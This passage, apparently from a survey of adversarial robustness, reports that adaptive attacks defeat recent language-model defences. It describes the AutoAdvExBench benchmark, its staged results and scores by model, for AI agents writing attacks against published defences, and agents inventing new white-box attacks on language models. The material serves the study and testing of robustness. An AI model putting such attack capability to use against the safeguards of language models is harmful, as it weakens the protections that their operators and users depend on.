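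Defences for language models have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past recent defences. On one subset, human testers succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

### AI agents that write attacks

Writing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, and AI agents can increasingly do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

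That is a lenient standard for measuring robustness. An attack that lowers a model's accuracy from 86% to 42% passes, even if a better attack would lower it to 0%. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can show that a defence's robustness is badly overstated, not whether it can find a tight upper bound on that robustness.

In the first version, from March 2025, agents worked through four stages. They had to get the model running, make it differentiable, take one sign step that worked, and extend this to PGD. The best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and completed the stages for this many of the 51:

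| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Running the model | 31 |
| Making it differentiable | 22 |
| One successful sign step | 13 |
| Successful PGD attack | 11 |

On 29 of the 51 defences, the agent never obtained a gradient, so improving PGD's steps could not have helped. Old software caused much of the difficulty, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never worked out how to fix it. Carlini and colleagues found that even giving an agent the paper with a published attack on the defence did not help much.

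In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, up from 21% for the best agent in March. A combination of several agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the scores almost certainly understate what agents can do now. Agents have also moved beyond applying known methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.
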